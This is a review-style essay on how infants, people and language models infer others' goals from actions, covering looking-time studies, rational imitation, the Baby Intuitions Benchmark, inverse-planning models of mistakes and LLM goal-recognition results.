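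Infants tend to look longer at things they didn't expect. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that the 6- and 9-month-olds in Woodward's study looked longer when the person reached to the same place as before but for a different toy. The infants seem to have remembered which toy she was after, and not just where her hand went. If her hand had merely flopped onto the first toy, an observer would have had much less reason to expect her to reach for it again.

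Ruis, Findeis and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Selectively Encode the Goal of an Agent's Reach?*, turned this into a test for language models. Their prompts contained examples in which the agent could be after either an object or a location. A prompt might describe Anna repeatedly taking a pear from the left-hand bowl, then swap the pear with the plum in the other bowl and leave the model to predict her next move. A model that tends to favour one explanation has a bias.

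Ruis and colleagues compared the size of this bias when an agent acted on purpose, when an agent acted by accident, and when something acted on an inanimate object. A model that attributes goals should show a stronger bias when the agent acts on purpose. Two models did, although their pattern differed from the human one and wasn't robust when Ruis and colleagues reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. An observer who understands what Anna wants should expect the same next move regardless of how her last one is worded, so this result suggests that the models were responding at least partly to the phrasing.

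Those models are now several generations old. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested newer ones with videos instead of prompts, so their study tests Woodward's idea afresh rather than replicating the earlier study. In half of the 200 videos, a living actor such as a girl or a dog moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed something inanimate, such as a ball, towards one of them. The objects then swapped places, and the viewer chose which of two pictures was more likely to come next. Treger and Ullman scored answers as correct if the viewer expected the living actor to go to the same object in its new place, or the ball to repeat its path. They tested eight models and 200 adults, who watched one video each.

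We can turn their accuracy figures into a measure of selectivity by taking how often a viewer expected the living actor to follow the object and subtracting how often the viewer expected the same of the ball.

| | Living actor follows the object | Inanimate thing follows the object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
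| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

Four of the models clearly distinguish living actors from things pushed by something else, and the other four don't. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than chance on the videos of living actors, which alone would suggest that it had failed. Comparing its results for the two kinds of actor shows that it does treat them differently, but has a strong general tendency to expect movements to repeat.

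Treger and Ullman didn't include living actors who touch an object by accident. A model could do well on their videos by assuming that girls and dogs have goals but balls don't, which would lead it to attribute a goal to a girl who had only tripped.

### Harm meant and harm done

Psychologists who study moral judgement separate accidents from failed attempts by varying intention and outcome independently. Suppose a man gives his neighbour a jar of wild mushrooms. He may believe they are safe or poisonous, and he may be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. If he wants to poison her but the mushrooms are harmless, he has attempted harm and failed. If he means well but the mushrooms make her ill, he has harmed her by accident. Observers who judge by outcomes will think worse of the accident than of the failed attempt, and those who judge by goals will do the opposite.

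Adults mostly judge how wrong such acts are by the agent's goal. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe experiments Fiery Cushman published in 2008, in which people judged an action wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted harm and believed it would occur, whether or not it did. But they also note that people sometimes infer a bad state of mind from a bad outcome, so human answers aren't a perfect standard for testing models.

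Blame depends on more than what someone intended. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Path Model of Blame, which holds that when harm is unintentional, people ask whether the person could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. A model might blame the well-meaning man for not checking his mushrooms while understanding that he didn't want to hurt anyone. A test of goal attribution should therefore ask what he intended as well as how much he is to blame.

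Tong and colleagues report that models did markedly worse on CogToM's task on intended and actual harm than on other intention tasks, though they give no exact scores for it. The questions seem clear, since pairs of human annotators chose the same answer 92.9% of the time.

One possible reason for such errors is that models are slow to suspect bad intentions. Wu and Shi (2026) studied this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, using stories about whistleblowers. The stories don't vary intention and outcome independently, but they do measure how readily a model attributes a wish to harm. In one story, Stephan works for an insurance company and discovers that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. He either keeps quiet or reports them to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study by other researchers, 201 people had explained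 in their own words why he acted this way. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, complete a sentence about what Stephan wanted, 100 times for each version of the story.

| | Share of answers that mention harming, embarrassing or getting back at the colleagues |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5% to 16.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with a sentence that gives Stephan a grudge | 55% to 93% |
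| Gemma 4 12B, with a sentence about Stephan moving an armchair | 0% to 7% |

The ranges cover the four versions of the story. The model can attribute malice when the story supplies a reason for it, but almost never does so otherwise. This is not unusual. When Wu and Shi had four Claude models rate a doctor who reported a colleague's fraud, all four rated his wish to harm the colleague lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points on a six-point scale.

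Gemma might have represented malice internally without expressing it in its ratings. To check, Wu and Shi used linear probes, simple statistical tools that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something, in this case a motive. When the doctor in the story reported the fraud to his clinic or the authorities, the probes found little more malice than the ratings expressed, and the small difference could have been due to chance. When Wu and Shi stated outright that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, both measures rose sharply, so the probes could detect malice.

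The model may still be right about Stephan, since the story doesn't reveal his motive and people may be too cynical. But a model with the same habit could easily misread the teasing aunt by assuming that she wants to hand over the car but can't. A test containing only sincere failed attempts would never expose this mistake, because the kind interpretation would always be correct.

### A matched pair for language models

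None of CogToM's 46 tasks compares an unwilling person with an unable one, and neither do the other studies of models described above. Such a test would be simple to write. Here is one possible pair.

- **Unable:** Dora is holding a toy car with a long string tied to it, and her niece Mia reaches for it. The string has caught round a table leg. Dora moves the car towards Mia until the string pulls tight, a few centimetres from Mia's fingers. Dora draws the car back and moves it forward again, and it stops in the same place.
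- **Unwilling:** Dora is holding a toy car with a long string tied to it, and her niece Mia reaches for it. The string lies loose on the table. Dora moves the car towards Mia and stops a few centimetres from Mia's fingers. Dora draws the car back and moves it forward again, and it stops in the same place.

Both stories then end with Mia's father cutting the string, and the model has to predict who will be holding the car a minute later. The better answer is Mia in the first story and Dora in the second. The stories don't contain words such as "tries" or "teases", and the question doesn't mention what anyone wants, so this tests applied attribution. A tester could ask separately what Dora wants, to check whether the model's explicit answer agrees with its prediction.

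A model could still get both right by answering "Mia" whenever the string is caught. A third story would reveal this. The string is again caught round the table leg, but Dora stops halfway, while it is still slack. The snag isn't what stopped her, and someone who wanted to hand over the car would be unlikely to stop there, so "Dora" is the better answer.

The model should get credit only if it answers all three correctly. Random guessing would succeed one time in eight, and a model that always assumes the best of Dora would fail every time. People should try the stories first, because some may think Dora will give in within a minute or Mia will grab the car. If people disagree about the answer, the story needs rewriting.

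## Inefficient actions and the assumption that people act efficiently

When Dora stops while the string is still slack, we conclude that she doesn't want to hand over the toy car, because someone who wanted to would have used the slack. Most goal attribution relies on a similar assumption about how people try to get what they want.

Inefficient actions can show whether an observer assumes that people act efficiently. An action is inefficient if it takes more time or effort than an available alternative that serves the same goal. It can still succeed. A man who walks round the block to reach the shop next door gets there, but an observer who knew his goal wouldn't have predicted his route.

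### The principle of rational action

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, the developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely (1998) call this assumption the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching that goal within the constraints of reality. In simple cases, that means the shortest or least effortful way. The principle relates an action, a goal and a set of physical constraints, so an observer who knows two of these can often infer the third.

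The classic evidence comes from a cartoon that Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues showed to 12-month-olds in 1995. A small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The rectangle then disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or moved straight to the large one. The infants looked longer at the jump. If they had only remembered the movement, they would have looked longer at the straight path, because the jump was already familiar.

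Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, point out that the infants might only have been telling normal from abnormal behaviour, because things heading for a goal don't usually take a roundabout route. Infants who had watched the circle jump from the start with nothing in its way formed no expectation about its later path, but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because those infants could just have got used to an odd movement.

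A later experiment is harder to explain in this way. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed 32 infants a red block approaching the only object on the screen. Half saw the block go round a wall, and half saw it take the same curved path without a wall. The object then moved to the other side, and a new object took its place. Of the 16 infants who had seen the wall, 12 looked longer when the block went to the new object than when it went to the old one, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen no wall. The infants apparently attributed a goal to the block only when its detour was necessary. Finding curved paths odd would not have led them to expect the block to approach one object rather than the other.

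None of this requires infants to think about minds. Csibra and Gergely argue that a one-year-old can explain the jump using only the real obstacle and the circle's future position, without attributing a desire or belief to the circle. Meltzoff left a similar question open about his toddlers.

### Copying an odd way of doing something

An observer who expects people to act efficiently should look for a reason when someone does a simple thing in a strange way. Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested this in 2002 with 14-month-olds, who watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Her hands were either on the table or holding a blanket round her shoulders. Schwier and colleagues report that a week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands pressed the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

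Gergely and colleagues called this *rational imitation*. On their account, when the woman's hands were busy, the infants understood that she had to use her head but that they could use their own hands. When her hands were free, the infants inferred that she must have had some reason to use her head, so they copied her.

Schwier and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12-month-olds. An adult made a toy dog enter a cardboard house through the chimney. Half of the infants first saw the dog try the door and fail because it was locked. For the others, the door stood open. When the infants had their turn, the door was always open. Of the 16 infants who had seen the dog ignore an open door, 13 used the chimney at least once, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen the locked door. However, the two groups didn't differ significantly on the first of the two trials.

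The main objection to the lamp experiment is that the blanket changed the adult's posture as well as her reasons for using her head. A baby who leans forward to touch a lamp with its head may need to prop itself up on its hands. Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that infants copy the head touch when the adult's posture matches one they can adopt themselves. They tested this in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* by having the adult keep each hand on a ball on the table. Her hands were occupied, but infants copied her most often in this condition and in the one where her hands were free. Paulus and colleagues found no evidence of rational inference in this experiment.

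Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that Paulus and colleagues' results have other explanations. One possible weakness is that an adult whose hands are resting on the balls can easily let go, so she may still seem to have chosen to use her head.

Attention is another possible explanation. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied, much as in the original experiment. But when infants first had time to get used to seeing her with her hands occupied, 11 of 15 copied it. Her hands were just as busy, so infants reasoning about her constraints should still have used their own hands. The blanket may have distracted the infants in the original study.

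The chimney study avoids the problem of posture because the infants moved the dog by hand in both conditions. But the evidence from imitation is weaker overall than that from the looking-time experiments.

### What a detour can mean

Suppose the woman carries the jar from the cupboard to the table the long way round a kitchen counter, although the short way looks clear.

| Explanation | In the kitchen | What to expect tomorrow |
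|---|---|---|
| Hidden constraint | The floor on the short side is wet. | She takes the short way if the floor is dry. |
| Another goal | She wants to check the oven as she passes. | She takes the long way if something is baking. |
| Mistake | She thinks the dog is asleep on the short side, but it is in the garden. | She takes the short way if she knows where the dog is. |
| Inefficient agent | She is half asleep and wanders about. | She could go either way. |

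If the floor is wet or there is bread in the oven, her route was efficient, and the observer had missed an obstacle or a goal. If she is wrong about the dog, her route was inefficient but sensible given what she believed. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children learn to think about minds partly to deal with such cases. When someone acts on a false belief or pretends, the action makes no sense in the real world. The child can still assume the person is rational by imagining a world in which the action would make sense and attributing that world to the person's mind.

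Only the last explanation requires dropping the assumption that people act efficiently. If the woman is wandering about, her path hardly shows where she wants to take the jar.

A single detour can't settle which explanation is right, because an observer can nearly always imagine a reason for it, such as a wet patch or an extra errand. The observer needs to see the behavior repeatedly, preferably in different circumstances. If someone takes the long way every morning for a week, even when the floor is dry, the oven is cold and the dog is in plain sight, a hidden reason becomes less plausible.

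### Surprise in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of repeated observation in a test for both infants and machines. Each item consists of short animations, seen from above, of simple shapes moving around a grid. The viewer watches the same agent in eight videos and then sees a test video.

In the efficiency items, an efficient agent goes round a barrier to reach an object. The barrier then disappears or moves, and the agent takes either the best new route or its old one, which is now inefficient. Because an inefficient route usually takes longer, other items place the object closer to the agent at the start, so that both routes take the same time. The benchmark also includes an inefficient agent, which follows the same curved paths from the beginning with no barrier present. The viewer should be surprised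 by a later inefficient route only if the agent was efficient before.

A neural network has no looking time, so Gandhi and colleagues measured its largest prediction error in each test video. They counted the network as correct if this error was larger for the video that should be more surprising, so guessing scores 50%.

They trained three networks on 28,000 simpler episodes, none of which had a surprising ending. Two of the networks predicted the agent's next movement. One of these processed moments of the earlier videos separately, and the other processed them in order. The third network predicted the next frame of the video. The table compares all three with a later model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

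| Accuracy (%) | Movement network, separate moments | Movement network, in order | Video network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a new efficient route, not the old one | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| The same, with equal travel times | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| More surprised by inefficiency from the efficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Expects the agent to want the same object, not the same place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |

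The networks were excellent at predicting short routes, but the two that processed the videos in order barely distinguished an agent that had always been direct from one that had always wandered. These two were also poor at inferring agents' goals. When there were two objects, they usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer one, regardless of which it had chosen before. A model can therefore predict efficient movement almost perfectly without attributing the right goal to the agent.

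Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model separately estimates each agent's preferences and efficiency, and updates both estimates after every video. It then checks whether the test video changes its estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency, or contains movements it can't explain. A pointless detour barely changes the efficiency estimate for a shape that has wandered through eight videos, but changes it sharply for a shape that has always moved directly, so the model treats the detour as implausible in the second case.

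The comparison was unequal because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the positions of everything in the grid, along with rules for how agents move and what each step costs, while the networks had to learn from video. The result shows that an adjustable estimate of each agent's efficiency is enough to solve these items, but it leaves open whether a network could learn to make one.

#### Do infants agree with the answer key?

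In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In the main experiment, 47 to 49 infants completed each task. The infants looked longer when a previously efficient agent took an inefficient route (p = .008).

The results for the inefficient agent are harder to interpret. Infants didn't look significantly longer when it took another inefficient route than when it took an efficient one (p = .119). On its own, this fits the benchmark's answer key, under which viewers should expect nothing in particular from such an agent. But infants' reactions to the two agents didn't differ significantly (p = .484). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has been inefficient. That conclusion rests on two null results, neither of which is strong evidence.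 Results from earlier infant studies also conflict, and what infants expect may depend on whether the new scene adds an obstacle or removes one.

The two papers even describe the networks in opposite ways, probably because the papers made different comparisons. Gandhi and colleagues (2021) compared the networks' surprise at inefficient routes taken by the two agents, and write that the networks wrongly expected even inefficient agents to act efficiently. Stojnić and colleagues (2023) compared the networks' surprise at efficient and inefficient routes taken by the same agent, and write that the networks expected efficiency only from efficient agents.

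Infants gave the expected response on only two of the benchmark's six tasks, one about efficient agents and one about preferring an object to a place, so a high score on the whole benchmark doesn't show that a model thinks like an infant. When Stojnić and colleagues compared the pattern of surprise across all six tasks, an imaginary viewer who was never surprised resembled the infants more closely than any of the three networks did. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold later found a closer match using a video transformer, a newer type of network, but they still found problems when they analyzed its errors.

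### How rational do language models expect people to be?

Adults are often less rational than the shapes in these videos. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models account for this.

In their first task, models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone who always maximised expected value would prefer it to a certain $5. Many people would take the $5. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 such problems for which they had data on what people really chose, and compared the models' predictions both with those choices and with the option that had the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. These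 are the results when the models reasoned step by step:

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

All five models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they did, and the two GPT-4 models' predictions followed it most closely. Step-by-step reasoning contributed to this. When GPT-4o answered directly, its predictions correlated with expected value at only 0.28, but they also matched people's choices less well (0.48). When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

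In the second task, the models instead inferred preferences from choices, which is closer to goal attribution. Someone who picks one sweet over a bundle of two others probably likes it a lot, but picking the only sweet on offer is weak evidence of liking it. The models compared 47 choices in pairs and judged which one suggested a stronger liking for a particular sweet. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings and about 0.95 with those of a rational model. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlations fell to 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the rational model.

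People also interpret each other's choices as if the chooser were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. A model can therefore agree with human observers and still be wrong about the person they are observing. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' gambles, so the first task shows that models overestimate people's rationality, but not whether models overestimate it more than people do. The researchers cite earlier work in which people underestimated how much risk affected others.

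These models date from 2024, and more recent work addresses related questions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models tend to maximise value in their own choices. This is relevant because Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked models to predict people's gambles or to choose as a person would. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a different error, in which ChatGPT-4o inferred too much from a choice. When people chose 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, both invented currencies, it concluded every time that they preferred Tenits, although the larger number was enough to explain the choice. To apply the principle of rational action properly, an observer has to consider the alternatives before attributing a preference.

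### Why expecting too much leads to the wrong goal

A failed action is rarely the best way to reach the person's goal. An observer who assumes that people never make mistakes will therefore look for another goal that the action served better, and the obvious candidate is whatever the action achieved. This observer would conclude that Kazuha, who misjudged his swing, meant to scratch the cat, and that the woman at the counter, who turned the lid the wrong way, wanted to tighten it. Taken to this extreme, the assumption of rationality produces the same answers as treating every outcome as a goal.

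The assumption that people act efficiently is less misleading when a failure comes from bad luck. A rational person's hand can slip, and an observer who allows for accidents can still infer that she wanted to open the jam jar. The assumption is more misleading when the failure comes from false beliefs or poor planning, because the fault lies in the person's own decisions. A woman who buttered her toast first and then couldn't grip the lid might seem not to care much about the jam.

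An observer who assumes that people act efficiently will also misread what they do after they fail. Suppose a man tries the same wrong key in his front door five times. He probably just wants to get in, since people who are tired or flustered do repeat failed actions. But a perfectly efficient agent would have tried another key after the first or second attempt, so the observer may decide that he is testing the lock or putting off going inside.

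Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether language models make these mistakes. Nobody in their gambling task failed at anything, and people can act sensibly without maximising expected value, for example by cautiously taking a certain $5 over a gamble worth slightly more on average. But a model that overestimates how carefully people weigh probabilities might well overestimate how carefully they plan.

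Expecting people to be incompetent wouldn't solve the problem. If the woman were equally likely to do anything, regardless of what she wanted, even ten twists of the lid would be no evidence that she wanted the jar open.

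## Calculating a goal from a plan that went wrong

*Inverse planning* is a way of calculating someone's goal from their actions, and it can allow for people who are usually, but not always, efficient. The observer works out how someone with each possible goal would probably act, then finds which goal would make the observed actions most probable.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

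$$P(g \mid a)=\frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here *g* is a possible goal, *a* is the observed action, and P(*g*) is how probable the goal seemed before the action. P(*a* | *g*) is the probability that someone with that goal would take that action. The denominator adds up P(*a* | *g*)P(*g*) for every possible goal, so that the resulting probabilities total 1. When the person acts again, the observer repeats the calculation with the new probabilities in place of P(*g*).

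The observer also needs a theory of how people act. A widely used one is the *noisy-rational* or *Boltzmann* policy, under which people usually take the best action but sometimes don't. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use a version of this formula:

$$P(a \mid s,g)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a')}}$$

Here *s* is the current situation, and C is the remaining cost of reaching the goal after the action, for example in steps. The probability of an action falls exponentially as C rises. The parameter beta (β) represents the person's reliability. When beta is 0, the person acts at random, and as it increases, the person takes the best action more consistently.

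### A cup, a plate and two doors

A man in a hallway wants either a cup or a plate, and an observer considers the two equally likely. The left door would leave him 4 steps from the cup and 8 from the plate. The right door would leave him 6 steps from each. He takes the left door.

With a beta of 1, a man who wants the cup would choose this door with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. A man who wants the plate would choose it with probability e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁶), or 0.12. The two goals were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that he wants the cup is now 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. With a beta of 0.25, the man is less reliable, so his choice of door is weaker evidence of his goal. The two probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and the probability that he wants the cup rises only to 0.62.

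Then he stops, and he never picks anything up. If the path is clear, a man who wants the cup has little reason to stop, so suppose he stops with probability 0.05. A man who wants the plate might well stop because he has noticed he took the wrong door, so suppose he stops with probability 0.60. If a table blocks the path, suppose either man stops with probability 0.60.

| With a beta of 1 | Probability if he wants the cup | Probability if he wants the plate | Cup's probability afterwards |
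|---|---|---|---|
| He takes the left-hand door | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| He then stops on a clear path | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| He then stops at a blocked path | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

On the clear path, the products are 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.044 for the cup and 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072 for the plate, so the probability that the cup is the goal falls to 0.044/(0.044 + 0.072) = 0.38. On the blocked path, stopping is equally probable under both goals, so the probability does not change.

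The man ends up without the cup either way. His failure is evidence that he doesn't want the cup only if someone who wanted it would have been less likely to fail than someone who didn't. An observer who sees only the outcome can't tell whether the probability that he wants the cup should be 0.38 or 0.88. Even partial knowledge of the cause helps. If the observer can't see the path but thinks it is as likely to be blocked as clear, a man who wants the cup would stop with probability 0.325, and the probability that this man wants it falls only to 0.80.

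### One wrong step

Raising beta without limit produces a perfectly rational agent, for whom every action except the best has probability zero. Suppose the man wants the cup but absent-mindedly takes the right-hand door. The probability that he wants the cup drops to zero and stays there, because Bayes' rule updates it by multiplication. Even if he then turned round, walked straight to the cup and drank from it, the calculation would still rule the cup out. If he takes a step that isn't the best for either goal, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

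With a beta of 1, choosing the left-hand door lowers the probability that the cup is the goal only to 0.12. A later step that favours the cup as strongly as that door counted against it would bring the probability back to 0.50, and a second such step would bring it to 0.88.

People often take wrong steps. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) counts 1,002 failed attempts in 144 recordings of people playing games whose rules they had to discover, about seven per recording. The players recovered from 916 of them. But *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) assumes that people always act rationally and make no mistakes, which it lists as a limitation.

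Human observers seem to allow for slips. In Ying and colleagues' treasure-hunting game, players could pay to watch someone else move before choosing their own route. They often watched one or two steps longer than a rational model did, perhaps because they thought the last step might have been a mistake.

But random slips are only one kind of mistake. The noisy policy treats each action as an independent random choice, whereas a man who has forgotten that a door is locked will walk all the way to it. If each step towards the door has a probability of 0.12 given his real goal, five steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 40,000, although he has made only one mistake.

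The formula also mishandles irreversible failures. When an action puts a goal permanently out of reach, the remaining cost becomes infinite, so the formula assigns that action probability zero for anyone who wanted the goal. Taken literally, this implies that a woman who drops her only key down a drain can't have wanted to get into her house.

### Agents who don't look far enough ahead

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeled noise in people's plans instead of in their actions. Their simulated agent searches ahead up to a limit that varies at random and is seldom very low or very high. A rough estimate of the distance to the goal guides the search. When it reaches the limit, the agent adopts a plan that leads to a promising position, carries it out, and searches again. One bad plan can therefore produce a long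 run of misguided actions that each make sense as part of that plan.

A program called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers the goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every action, it extends the guesses and gives more weight to those that fit what the agent did.

One of the tests is a maze game in which the agent wants one of three gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one recording, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It uses up its key on the first door instead of collecting the two keys at the bottom of the maze, and gets stuck. SIPS rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it, and identifies blue as the goal when the agent unlocks the first of the blue gem's doors. Some earlier methods can't infer a goal from a dead end because they assume that the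 agent can always still reach its goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer the agent's goal in ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The inferences from SIPS correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that uses the noisy policy. This was a small pilot study, but the gap is wide. In one recording, the agent fetches a key and then turns back for another, which shows that it wants the blue gem. The standard method continued to favour the yellow gem, because under the noisy policy an agent quite often undoes what it has just done.

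SIPS is less impressive at identifying the correct goal. After three-quarters of a recording from the gem game, its top choice was correct 74% of the time. A version of the standard method that had seen the recordings in advance was correct 80% of the time, while one that had not seen them was correct 33% of the time, the same as guessing among three gems. The inefficient recordings also came from the same kind of limited planner that SIPS assumes. When five people played the game instead, SIPS identified their goals 79% of the time, so its accuracy doesn't depend entirely on that match.

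### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

People also make mistakes while carrying out a good plan, and sometimes they misremember their goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the limited planner.

| Mistake | How the model produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent temporarily swaps its goal for a similar one. | It spells "paer" instead of "pear". |
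| Plan | The agent searches only a limited way ahead. | It locks itself out of reach of a gem. |
| Action | The agent occasionally does something it didn't plan. | It drops a block in the wrong place. |

The researchers tested the model on the gem game and on a game in which the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Each game had 16 recordings, and in most of them the agent made mistakes. The recordings paused at intervals so that people could say which goals seemed most likely. The analysis included 18 people for the gem game and 27 for the word game. The full model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem game and 0.86 in the word game, higher than any simpler model's.

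In two recordings, the noisy policy wrongly favoured a goal that was easier to reach after the agent's mistake. In the first, the agent wants the red gem but wastes a key on the first of two doors. People recognised the goal as soon as that door opened, even though they knew the agent would never get the gem. At that moment, the noisy policy assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. In the second, the agent stacks the letters "paer". People understood that it was trying to spell "pear", while the noisy policy favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

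The noisy policy did better with brief mistakes. It matched people's judgements slightly better than the full model did when the gem-seeking agent took a few false steps. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the word game, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which look much like random slips. But to fit people's judgements across the whole gem game, Alanqary and colleagues had to set the policy's reliability to 0.125, the lowest value they tried, whereas the best value in the word game was 2. A single reliability value therefore has to account for very different kinds of error.

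People seem able to infer the goal behind a mistake without identifying exactly what went wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked afterwards whether the agent had made a mistake, people noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem game and 70% in the word game. But in the word game they correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

These models cover slips and poor planning, but not giving up on a goal, which is another common reason for stopping. Their agents might temporarily confuse one goal with another, but they never stop wanting the original. The probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60 for the man who stopped were invented and could not have come from either model. The people in these experiments also had an easier task than most observers, because they could see the whole maze and chose from a short list of goals.

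### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can read a description of someone's actions and guess their goal without any explicit calculation. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way on 18 written scenarios and compared their answers with those of 46 people. In one scenario, Alice is on an obstacle course with three trophies. The gold one is 2 steps east of her, the silver one is 3 steps south, and the bronze one is 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze trophy, because she had already walked past the silver one, but both language models chose silver.

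Under inverse planning, her walking past the silver trophy is strong evidence that she didn't want it, because someone who wanted it would have stopped. The models may just have picked a trophy that was close to her. Across all the scenarios, GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.66 and GPT-3.5's at 0.10.

Those models are now very old. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer ones on problems from automated planning research: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck and operating robots at a dock. Each model received the rules, the starting position, a list of possible goals (14.5 on average) and some of the agent's actions in order. It then scored every goal and returned the one with the highest score, or all of them if several tied.

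For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues used a conventional program that counts *landmarks*, which are actions that anyone pursuing a particular goal must take. The program picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks completed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct goal was among those returned.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
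|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-4o did no better with all of the actions than with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge of which goals are plausible and didn't use the new evidence. GPT-OSS had an early lead over the landmark program, partly because the scoring favors returning more goals. With a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS returned an average of 4.9 goals, while the landmark program returned 1.3. By the end, GPT-OSS also returned only 1.3, so extra goals didn't inflate its final score.

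Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best at the time. The amount of reasoning may explain this, since GPT-OSS produced six to nine times as much text per problem. The required format also put the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason before answering had to give its scores before working through the problem. The result doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would do if it worked through each action first.

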